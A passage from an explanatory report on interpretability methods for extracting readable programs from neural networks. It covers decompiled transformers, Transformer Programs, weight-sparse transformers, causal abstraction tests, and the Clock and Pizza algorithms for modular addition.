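The program a network implements can change during training. In a harder copying task, symbols may repeat but no pair of neighbours occurs twice. After 3,300 training steps, one network compared the current and previous symbols separately and added the two sets of scores, so a position matching both scored highest. By the end of training, it used a feed-forward layer to combine three neighbouring symbols into one variable, with a separate entry for every possible triple. Its accuracy had hardly changed, but its program was harder to read.

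### A sort that nobody wrote

The sorting network has one layer with one head. Its program, again without the final softmax, is:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=A)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
```

Here A is a learned matrix that gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, with scores falling as the numbers get larger. Suppose the input is 10, 15, 4, 9, and the network has just written 4 and 9. We'll use made-up scores of 6 for the number 10, 3 for the number 15, and 0 for every number up to 9. Softmax over just the four input numbers gives 10 a weight of 0.95 and 15 a weight of 0.05. The function in the third line picks out the largest of these weights, so the network writes 10.

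After 15 there is no larger number, so the attention spreads over everything, and the same function turns this flat mixture into the end marker. The separator has its own row in A, which starts the list by favouring the smallest number.

The RASP sort in the previous section needs two layers because it ranks the numbers before moving them. The learned program repeatedly picks the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote, without computing ranks. This is much like selection sort, a standard method that keeps taking the smallest remaining item. This approach suits the task because the network writes one number at a time and can read its last output. By contrast, the networks that Weiss and colleagues trained had to produce the whole sorted list at once.

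The program also suggests that the network would fail on lists with repeated numbers, which never appear in this task. A rule that always moves to a larger number would turn 4, 2, 7, 2, 5 into 2, 4, 5, 7, losing one of the 2s. This remains a prediction until someone tests the network on such lists.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a fixed rule. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For the languages, the network had to predict which symbols could come next. For each task, they tried many network sizes and settings and kept the network that worked best on long inputs.

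| | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no network generalised were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats. We can learn little from the addition network, because it got only half of the sums right even at the lengths it was trained on.

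Comparisons within a task are more informative. Huang and colleagues could not decompile one network that had learned to count from one number to another, which got 24% of sequences of 51 to 100 symbols right and none of the longer ones. They could decompile another network that was more than 99% accurate at every length. The list-copying network showed the same pattern over the course of training. At step 1,400, it was 99.9% accurate on short lists and 81% accurate on the longest ones, and decompilation failed. Decompilation succeeded on the final network, which was 99% accurate on the longest lists.

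Generalising and being decompilable match less closely in the experiment with ten random seeds per task. For copying lists without repeated neighbours, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. For solving three interleaved majority problems, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised.

The nine successes among formal languages also include some very easy cases. The program for strings of only 1s ignores its input and always allows the same symbols. Two other programs use only a single table that lists which symbols may follow the current one, without attention.

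The program for the language of correctly nested brackets up to four levels deep computes the frequencies of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. It allows another opening bracket only while the frequency of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the frequency of the start marker. Since the start marker occurs exactly once, its frequency equals the contribution of a single symbol, so the program can check that fewer than four brackets are open without converting frequencies into counts.

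### What a failure to decompile means

Huang and colleagues argue that people shouldn't expect to decompile networks that fail on longer inputs, because such networks probably rely on heuristics that have no short D-RASP program. They therefore see a failed decompilation as a finding about the network rather than a defect of the method. They concede that the method could also miss a short program, for instance when the linear layer norm assumption doesn't hold, but they think this is uncommon.

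The five failures among the generalising formal-language networks make that harder to accept. Either these networks generalise without a short D-RASP program, which would be evidence against the length-generalisation conjecture, or they have one that the method missed. The clearest example is bracket strings, where Huang and colleagues decompiled the networks for nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12, but not the one for depth 3, although it was perfectly accurate at every length they tested. Since depth 3 lies between depths that were decompiled, its language presumably has an equally simple program, but that network may have learned something more complicated.

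Huang and colleagues checked whether layer normalisation alone caused the failures. When they kept it in its original form and pruned the networks that had failed, most still needed a large share of their connections. This supports their view that the computations were tangled. Theory also predicts that no C-RASP program exists for one of the five languages, in which a string must end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. Huang and colleagues raise the possibility that the network for this language may have appeared to generalise only because the test strings were too easy.

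Networks that don't generalise can also have short programs. The Neural GPU's adder, with its limit on long carries, is roughly an example. Huang and colleagues tested a related possibility on six networks that were nearly perfect at training lengths but poor on the longest inputs. They required the programs to match the networks only on inputs of up to 50 symbols. Three of the six could then be decompiled, but for the other three the match was still close to zero once layer normalisation was made linear.

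So for half of these networks, the obstacle was their erratic behaviour on long inputs, not how they solved the task on short ones. Huang and colleagues reply that a program for short inputs wouldn't explain why the network fails on long ones, because the program and the network no longer agree there. They are right if the aim is to explain the failure, but such a program would still describe how the network computes its correct answers.

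### How much of the network the program explains

Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. The threshold is stricter for tasks with longer outputs. To find the most frequent character, the program has to match the network on only one output symbol. To sort 50 numbers, it must match on 51 symbols in a row, so a 90% match rate implies agreement on about 99.8% of individual symbols if errors are independent. The finished sorting program only just reaches the threshold, while the programs for the most frequent character match at least 99% of the time. The average match rate over all decompiled networks is 95%.

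Some finished programs fall below 90% because replacing learned parts with named ones after pruning can reduce the match. One program for the interleaved majority problems dropped from 92% to 80%, and one for counting dropped from 94% to 86%. For both tasks, a different network yielded a program above 90%. All these figures come from random inputs, so they could miss rare cases such as the long carries on which the Neural GPU failed.

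Much of each program also consists of learned matrices and functions that have no names. In the published programs, the library accounts for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward functions. The sorting program is only a handful of lines long, shorter than the RASP sort with tie-breaking, but its matrix A has 22,500 entries for the 150 possible numbers alone, and its key function is also unnamed.

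In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues answer that the leftover matrices are still readable, because their rows and columns stand for symbols and positions. A person who sees A as a coloured grid can spot the pattern "slightly larger than the current number" at once. This works well for sorting, where the natural order of numbers makes the pattern visible. It is less convincing for the network that copies lists without repeated neighbours, because its matrices have a row for every possible triple of symbols. The project page lets readers click on each line of a program to see its matrix and compare shorter and longer programs for the same network.

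The method is also restricted to transformers with absolute position encodings, as in GPT-2, whereas most recent language models encode positions differently. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalisation is best developed for it. They add that many of their programs never use `pos`, so these would also make sense for a transformer without position encodings.

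Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to become a short RASP program, since its training data mixes grammar, facts and many other things. They think it more likely that language models contain short subprograms for particular tasks. Their main evidence is the induction heads found in real language models, which do essentially what the list-copying program does. They have not yet tried to extract such a subprogram from a language model.

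## Can a network be trained so that its program can be read off?

Huang and colleagues start from a trained transformer and hope that it contains a short program. Other researchers restrict the network before training so that any solution it learns corresponds exactly or nearly to a program. This makes translation into code easy, and sometimes fully mechanical. But a restricted network may perform worse than an ordinary one, or training may fail to find a program that the network could represent.

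Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, point out that even if a network's layers mirror the steps of an algorithm, ordinary training can move its weights to values with no clear relation to that algorithm. They start from weights that implement a known algorithm exactly and limit how far training can move them. The methods below are for cases where nobody has supplied the algorithm.

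### Formulas for the messages in a graph network

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer et al., 2020) trained graph networks to predict how particles move. For each pair of particles, a small network computes a vector called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second small network turns the total into the particle's acceleration. In Newtonian mechanics, the sum of the forces on a particle likewise determines its acceleration, so the messages may encode forces.

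If each message has a hundred entries, the network can spread the force over all of them. To prevent this, Cranmer and colleagues either gave the message only as many entries as space has dimensions, or penalised large entries so that training pushed most of them to zero. In a plane, the two remaining entries must carry both components of the force, but they may carry mixtures such as Fx + Fy and Fx − Fy, because the second network can undo the mixing. They checked whether the entries were linear combinations of the true force components, then fitted formulas to them. The formulas matched several known force laws, apart from this mixing. In a dark-matter simulation, they found a new formula that predicted unfamiliar data better than the network it came from.

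Fitting each part separately makes the search much easier, because the formula for one message may need only a few symbols, while a formula for the motion of a whole system of particles would be very long.

Cranmer later wrote PySR, a widely used symbolic regression tool that searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm. It keeps several populations of candidate formulas. At each step, it draws a few formulas at random from a population, copies one of the best, makes a random change to the copy, and replaces an old member with it. The change may replace an operator, alter a constant, or insert or delete part of the formula. Sometimes PySR swaps parts of two formulas instead. It also simplifies formulas, tunes their constants numerically, and passes good formulas between populations.

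Suppose the inputs (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2) should give 3, 5 and 8. The candidate u + v is too low by 1, 2 and 3. A mutation that turns it into 1.7·u + v reduces these errors to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Numerical tuning then moves 1.7 to 2, which reduces the errors to zero. PySR reports the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, so the user can see where extra symbols stop improving accuracy. It can't guarantee finding the best formula, and it only uses the operators the user allows.

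### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict a transformer so that they can convert it directly into Python. As in Tracr's compiled networks, every variable has its own part of the residual stream. Each attention head or feed-forward layer writes its output as a new variable. Most variables are categorical.

A head has three selectors, which choose one variable each as its query, key and value. It also has a table that matches every query value with exactly one key value. In a head that fetches the previous symbol, for instance, the table matches position 3 with position 2, position 4 with position 3, and so on. The head copies a single value from the nearest position with a matching key, or reads the start marker if nothing matches. Other heads add up numbers over all matching positions, which lets them count. Each feed-forward layer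 reads only two variables, so a lookup table can describe it completely.

Training can't adjust such discrete choices gradually, so Friedman and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax. Every option has a learned score. During training, the method adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a number called the temperature and applies softmax. If two variables have scores of 2 and 1 after the noise, a temperature of 3 gives them weights of 0.58 and 0.42. The head then reads a blend of both variables, and training can adjust the scores. A temperature of 0.01 gives weights of practically 1 and 0. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, then keep the option with the highest score.

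In the resulting Python program, each head becomes a function made of `if` statements and each feed-forward layer becomes a lookup table. For each possible output, a final classifier adds up a learned score from every variable. The program does exactly what the discretised transformer does, so translating it takes no guesswork, as it would for an ordinary network.

On a small task with alternating letters and numbers, a network with two heads learned the induction mechanism that Huang and colleagues later found in their list-copying network. Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs on the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP, with inputs of at most 16 symbols for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated this with more network sizes and also measured how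 often the entire answer was right. The figures are percentages for the best networks:

| Task | Symbols right (Friedman and colleagues) | Symbols right (Lee and colleagues) | Whole answers right (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Count the symbols that are equally frequent | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
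| Sort | 99.83 | 100 | 100 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Check one kind of bracket | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check two kinds of bracket | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |

Transformer Programs became less accurate when Friedman and colleagues increased the maximum sequence length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16. Ordinary transformers also got worse, but in the hardest setting they were more accurate by over 50 percentage points. On list reversal at this size, randomly initialised Transformer Programs got about 24% of symbols right.

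This architecture can implement a correct program for reversal with only two layers of one head each. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention layers to this solution by hand, chose the variables for the feed-forward layer, and trained the rest, accuracy reached 99.9% in two of three runs. When they initialized the second head's matching table randomly instead, accuracy dropped to between 19% and 40%, because training had trouble finding the right attention patterns.

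### Long programs and hidden errors

The code is often long. The best sorting program has 1,503 lines, or 635 after automatic clean-up. Friedman and colleagues studied a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines and found that it uses a collection of heuristics. For example, one head looks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones, then raises the score of whichever symbol it finds for that position. A reader can follow each rule, but together the rules don't form a recognisable sorting method like the one in Huang and colleagues' much shorter program.

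Transformer Programs were also trained to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. The best program reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a method that looks at each word separately. The program was more likely to label a word as a location if the word followed a preposition such as "at". The Transformer Program and the ordinary transformer were both small and started from pretrained word vectors, so the comparison doesn't extend to modern language models.

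Readable code helped Lee and colleagues explain individual errors. One program for counting occurrences answered every test example correctly, but an automatic search for counterexamples showed that it failed on a list of seven 4s. The code counted seven 4s but returned 6, because the classifier had no label for 7 and no training example needed one. Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs need that label, so a random test would easily miss the fault. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, all five were correct on every possible input.

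The program for ranking symbols by frequency was harder to understand. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. At the second position, one head correctly counted four 4s, but the classifier used this count to penalize the answer 3 by 8.6 and the answer 4 by only 1.4. Without that count, 3 would have scored slightly higher than 4. This explains one mistake, but Lee and colleagues did not work out the overall algorithm of the program, which has more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and feed-forward components.

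They also measured how much accuracy can be lost by moving to discrete choices. Partway through training, one network added numbers correctly 90.5% of the time while it could still blend its options, but the program extracted from it then was right only 14.2% of the time. By the end of the run, when the temperature was low, the network's accuracy was 56.1%.

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) tries to make this transition smoother. Its training starts with Gumbel-softmax and gradually shifts to a version of sparsemax, a function similar to softmax that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0. The method also changes the embeddings and adds attention that accounts for uncertainty and, for numerical variables, position. Lee and colleagues implemented these changes themselves and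 got worse results than their baseline. Their test was narrow, and they changed the training data at the same time, so their result is weak evidence about the method in general.

### The Discrete Transformer

Transformer Programs represent arithmetic as tables. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) wanted formulas instead, so every variable in the Discrete Transformer they present in *Weights to Code* is a single number. Each attention head learns to pick one earlier position and copy a number from it. Small feed-forward modules do the arithmetic, usually with two inputs each, and the output is a weighted sum of all the variables. The selections become discrete as the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, through the transition from softmax to sparsemax described above.

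After training, Zhang and colleagues look for one of two patterns in each head. A head may always read from a fixed distance, such as one position back, or it may read the largest or smallest number within a recent window. They test for each pattern by measuring how often the head follows it. Some heads match neither pattern, but they found that these had no effect on the final programs. For each feed-forward module, they record inputs and outputs and use PySR to find a formula. They then work backwards from the network's output, replacing each variable with its definition until only the network's inputs remain.

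One of their tasks is the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With clearer names, and with two heads that both fetch the previous bit merged into one variable, the extracted program is:

```
h = 3.57 * (previous - 0.41) * (current - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * h + 0.17 * current + 0.17 * previous
```

It gives the right answer for all four inputs after rounding:

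| Current | Previous | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.010 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.474 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.474 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.633 | −0.014 |

Multiplying out the brackets gives approximately

output = 0.01 + 0.99 · current + 0.99 · previous − 2.00 · current · previous

Rounding the coefficients to whole numbers leaves x + y − 2xy, which equals the parity of two bits exactly.

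The formula probably doesn't describe how the network computes its result. A feed-forward module built from ReLUs can't multiply two numbers in general, and two bits give PySR only four distinct data points, which many formulas fit equally well. The program for the "and" of two bits contains a division by (second bit − 0.52). These formulas reproduce each module's results on the inputs that occur, but the module may compute them differently. Because PySR fits one small module at a time, the program still shows which numbers each module reads and where its result goes. For the task of finding the larger of the last two numbers, where Zhang and colleagues let PySR use ReLU, the simplified program was b + ReLU(a − b), the formula from the beginning of this report.

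The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. MIPS had solved 21 of the same 24. On the other four, the Discrete Transformer's accuracy was 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for checking brackets, 0.67 for dividing a binary number by three (`div_3`) and 0.02 for simulating motion in a magnetic field (`magnetic`). On `magnetic`, the network's mean squared error was still 112 after training, so there was no good solution to extract. Zhang and colleagues also extracted accurate formulas for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as computing a moving average. MIPS can't handle tasks of this kind.

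The choice of tasks favours the method. Zhang and colleagues took most tasks from the MIPS benchmark but left out those whose rule PySR's standard operators can't express, such as recognising palindromic bit strings. The results therefore show how well the method works when a suitable formula is known to exist.

Some of the programs also depend on the length of the list. For tasks that require memory, such as a running total, the network also receives its earlier outputs as input. The program extracted for the running total adds the current number to the one nine positions back. This works because the lists have ten numbers, so when the current number is the latest total, the next number to add is nine positions back. In a list of twelve, it would be eleven positions back, and the program would add the wrong number.

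Restrictions can also steer the network towards a particular program. With no feed-forward modules, the network found the larger of two numbers with a head that looks for the maximum. In a simulated spring, it normally learned the rule

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

where x is the input and y the output. When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two outputs, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. This follows from the first rule if one replaces yₜ₋₁ with yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁. A researcher who wants a formula in a certain form may find this useful, but it also means that the architecture partly determines which program comes out.

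### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, impose a looser restriction on small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, but they don't require the remaining weights to form a program. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

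Gao and colleagues looked for circuits by writing 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that still performs well with every other component fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

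The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second. In RASP-like notation, with simplified values, this comes to:

```
is_quote = 1 if token is a quotation mark, else 0
kind     = +1 if double, -1 if single
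found    = select(is_quote, 1, ==)
answer   = aggregate(found, kind)
```

Gao and colleagues worked out their description by hand and present it as a diagram and text, not code. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. With two open brackets among 10 symbols the average is 0.2, but among 40 symbols it is only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a single open bracket among 10. (Huang and colleagues' bracket program avoids this problem by using the start marker for comparison.) Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Predicting new errors is one of the main uses of a program, and a description can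 do this without being written as code.

Their third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable, was only partly interpretable. Some nodes in the circuits have other functions elsewhere, and some carry information in how active they are, so an on-or-off variable can't replace them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models. Explaining individual weights still leaves much to explain about how thousands of them work together.

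Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

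### Do these programs explain the models in use?

All of these methods explain networks that researchers built to be explained. The code of a Transformer Program does not directly explain how an ordinary language model does the same task, since the two may have learned different algorithms.

This doesn't matter for some purposes. Cranmer and colleagues wanted a law of physics, and a formula that predicts new data is useful regardless of what another network would have done. People can also run the readable model instead of the opaque one, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, but the readable model has to perform well enough, and so far it does so only on small problems.

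Gao and colleagues want to use sparse models to understand dense ones, so they train a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back at every layer. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

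These experiments show that the dense model contains a direction that influences its choice of quotation mark, but not that it computes this choice with the same few neurons and the same attention head. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. In the bracket task, dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as the sparse circuit predicted, even though they had not been trained to match it. The dense models may use the same averaging method, or a different one with the same weakness.

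Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger dense models. It would take less compute to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as when a model deceives its users or refuses a request, because the sparse model would need to imitate much less of the dense model. Most of the dense model would remain unexplained.

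## How can one tell that the program is what the network actually runs?

Huang and colleagues accepted a program if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. This is the weakest of several tests. Researchers can also compare the program and the network on inputs unlike the training data, or replace one component of the network with code. They can change values inside the network and check whether the program predicts the effect. The strongest test is to prove something about the network from its weights.

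### Agreement on outputs

Random tests can miss rare errors such as the Neural GPU's failures on long carries, which affect roughly one random 2,000-bit sum in two thousand. If a network made only those errors, a researcher who compared it with ordinary addition on 1,000 such sums would have a 61% chance of seeing no difference.

A formula may match a network's outputs almost perfectly and still reveal nothing about the steps the network takes. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) explain a network's output on one input at a time. For a language model, they choose ten words or phrases in a prompt and run the model on all 1,024 ways of masking some of them. They then fit a sum of terms, each of which adds a fixed amount if all the words in some group are present, or if at least one of them is. With a term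 for every group, such a sum can match any network exactly, because it has more adjustable numbers than there are masked prompts, but they found that 100 terms were enough for an almost perfect match (R² = 0.997) across image, language and 3D-shape models. However, they attribute these patterns to the network as a whole, not to particular neurons, so their formula doesn't describe any internal step.

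Inputs outside the training range are a harder test, because programs that agree on short inputs often disagree on long ones. The program should also reproduce the network's mistakes on these inputs. Reed and de Freitas's bubble sorter began to miscount its steps at around 60 numbers, so a program that sorts 100 numbers correctly is a poor description of that network.

Testing outputs cannot distinguish between programs that agree on every possible input, and researchers have found two such programs in networks trained on modular addition.

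### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way with a modulus of 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. This task has only 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to test them all. The researchers found that the networks used a trigonometric method, which later work called the Clock algorithm.

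With a modulus of 12, the Clock algorithm places each number n on a circle at an angle of 30n degrees. The number 9 sits at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 sits at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). Two standard identities add the angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The result is (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, which is the position of 2. The network then scores every possible answer c, whose angle is C, by cos(A + B − C). The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

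With a modulus of 113, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which leaves little room for error. The trained networks therefore use several circles, each multiplying the angles by a different whole number k. For a modulus of 12, k = 5 puts neighbouring numbers 150° apart, so 1 and 3 score −0.87 on that circle. Adding these scores to those from the k = 1 circle gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours. The next-highest total is now 1, for the numbers 0 and 4.

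Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different algorithm in similar networks whose attention always gave equal weight to both numbers. Such attention averages the two points on the circle. For 9 and 5, the average is the midpoint (−0.43, −0.25), which lies halfway between the centre and 7. In general:

midpoint = cos((A − B)/2) · (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

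The second factor depends only on the sum, so every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. For example, the midpoint of 0 and 2 is near 1, and the midpoint of 8 and 6 is near 7. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and these lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

In a simplified version of the algorithm, the score for an answer is the midpoint's distance from the centre along that answer's line, minus its distance from the line. For 9 and 5, the answer 2 scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, the answer 3 scores 0.48 − 0.13 = 0.35, and the answer 8 scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Both distances are absolute values, each of which a pair of ReLUs can compute. The Clock has to multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, which is harder for ReLUs.

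The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, so every answer scores zero. With an odd modulus such as 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still give weak scores. The other circles can compensate, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

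The scores can therefore reveal which algorithm a network runs even when its answers can't. On a single circle, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair of inputs, while the Pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.5 for 9 + 5. The Pizza's score depends on the difference between the two inputs, and Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the networks apart.

### Changing values inside the network

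Replacing a component with code, as Hayes and colleagues do with attention heads, tests one part of a program at a time. If the network still works, the code is a good enough substitute for that component. But the component may compute its output through different steps than the code does, and the rest of the network remains unexplained.

Interchange interventions test the steps of a whole program. The theory behind them is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the other variables. A network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and a program can also be written as a causal model. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant.

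To compare the two, a researcher needs an alignment. It assigns each variable of the program its own group of network variables, and a function that translates the group's values into the program variable's value. Some network variables may remain unassigned. Let τ translate a full state of the network into a state of the program, and let ω translate interventions. The program is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

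τ(state of the network after i) = state of the program after ω(i)

In other words, changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the program.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed program is:

```
s = x + y
output = s + z
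```

For the input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), s is 9. If we run the program on (1, 2, 3) but set s to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, we record the activations that supposedly hold s while it processes (4, 5, 6). We then run it on (1, 2, 3), paste in the recorded activations and check whether it outputs 12.

One swap is weak evidence. In this example, a network that stored y + z in the same place would also output 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12, and so would one that stored x + z. Taking the activations from (4, 7, 9) instead separates these possibilities:

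| What the activations hold | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 14 |
| y + z | 17 |
| x + z | 15 |
| x | 9 |
| x + y + z | 20 |
| nothing that later steps use | 6 |

The last row shows an advantage of swaps over probes, which are small models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. A probe may detect x + y in a place that no later step uses, but a swap there would leave the output at 6.

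If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs to swap between. For larger problems, researchers test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the program predicts.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a difficult set of English logic problems in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and its activations partly matched the tree of steps that generated the correct answers. An LSTM got 46% right and showed no such match.

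A variable may be spread over many neurons that also store other things. Distributed alignment search deals with this by rotating the activation space and swapping only some of the new coordinates. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs match the program's predictions as often as possible.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used this search on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate. By layer 11, only the total fitted. In between, each partial sum fitted only some of the time. The best was x + y, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. The two-line program above is therefore only partly accurate for this network.

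Pîslar and colleagues respond by letting the program vary with the input, so that it uses x + y on some inputs and another partial sum, or no intermediate step, on others. This describes the network more accurately, but it also shows that accuracy alone is a poor goal, because a program with no intermediate steps can't be wrong about them. The variable x + y + z scored 100% at every layer, even early ones where the network had not yet added anything, because swapping everything that matters to the output always changes the output as predicted.

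### Several programs for one network

Even an informative program may not be the only one that passes. Suppose that a layer stores x, y and z as three separate numbers, and the next layer adds them all at once. A researcher can also describe the first layer with the coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y, which amounts to a rotation with some rescaling. For the input (1, 2, 3), u is 3 and v is −1. Replacing u with 11, its value for (4, 7, 9), while keeping v at −1 is the same as setting x to 5 and y to 6, so the network outputs 5 + 6 + 3 = 14. A program that first computes x + y also predicts 14. Programs that start with y + z or x + z get equally perfect scores with suitable coordinates, although the network never computes any of these partial sums as a separate step.

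Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how common such ambiguity is by listing all candidate explanations for very small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also found that several algorithms could align with the same network, and that the same algorithm could align in several places. Sun and Toneva describe this as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

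The problem becomes much worse if the translation between network and program can be any non-linear function. If every input produces different activations in a layer, the layer still contains all the information about the input. A flexible enough function can then itself compute the program's variable and the activations that would produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned with any network in this way. They also aligned an algorithm with language models that had random weights. These models couldn't complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, but the alignment reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on that task.

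Researchers can allow only linear translations, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. These can do little of the computation themselves, and they fit a common hypothesis that networks store features as directions. But the restriction is justified only as far as that hypothesis is true, and the three-number example shows that several programs can still match the network under linear translations. Researchers can also fit the same kind of translation to an untrained copy of the network. If it scores just as well there, the score is not evidence about what training produced.

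Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That seems reasonable for many practical purposes, but it is less reassuring for safety. Someone may rely on a program's predictions in untested situations, where two programs that passed the same tests may disagree.

### The right level of description

Programs that seem to be competing explanations may also be versions of one more abstract program. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of an algorithm they call an approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

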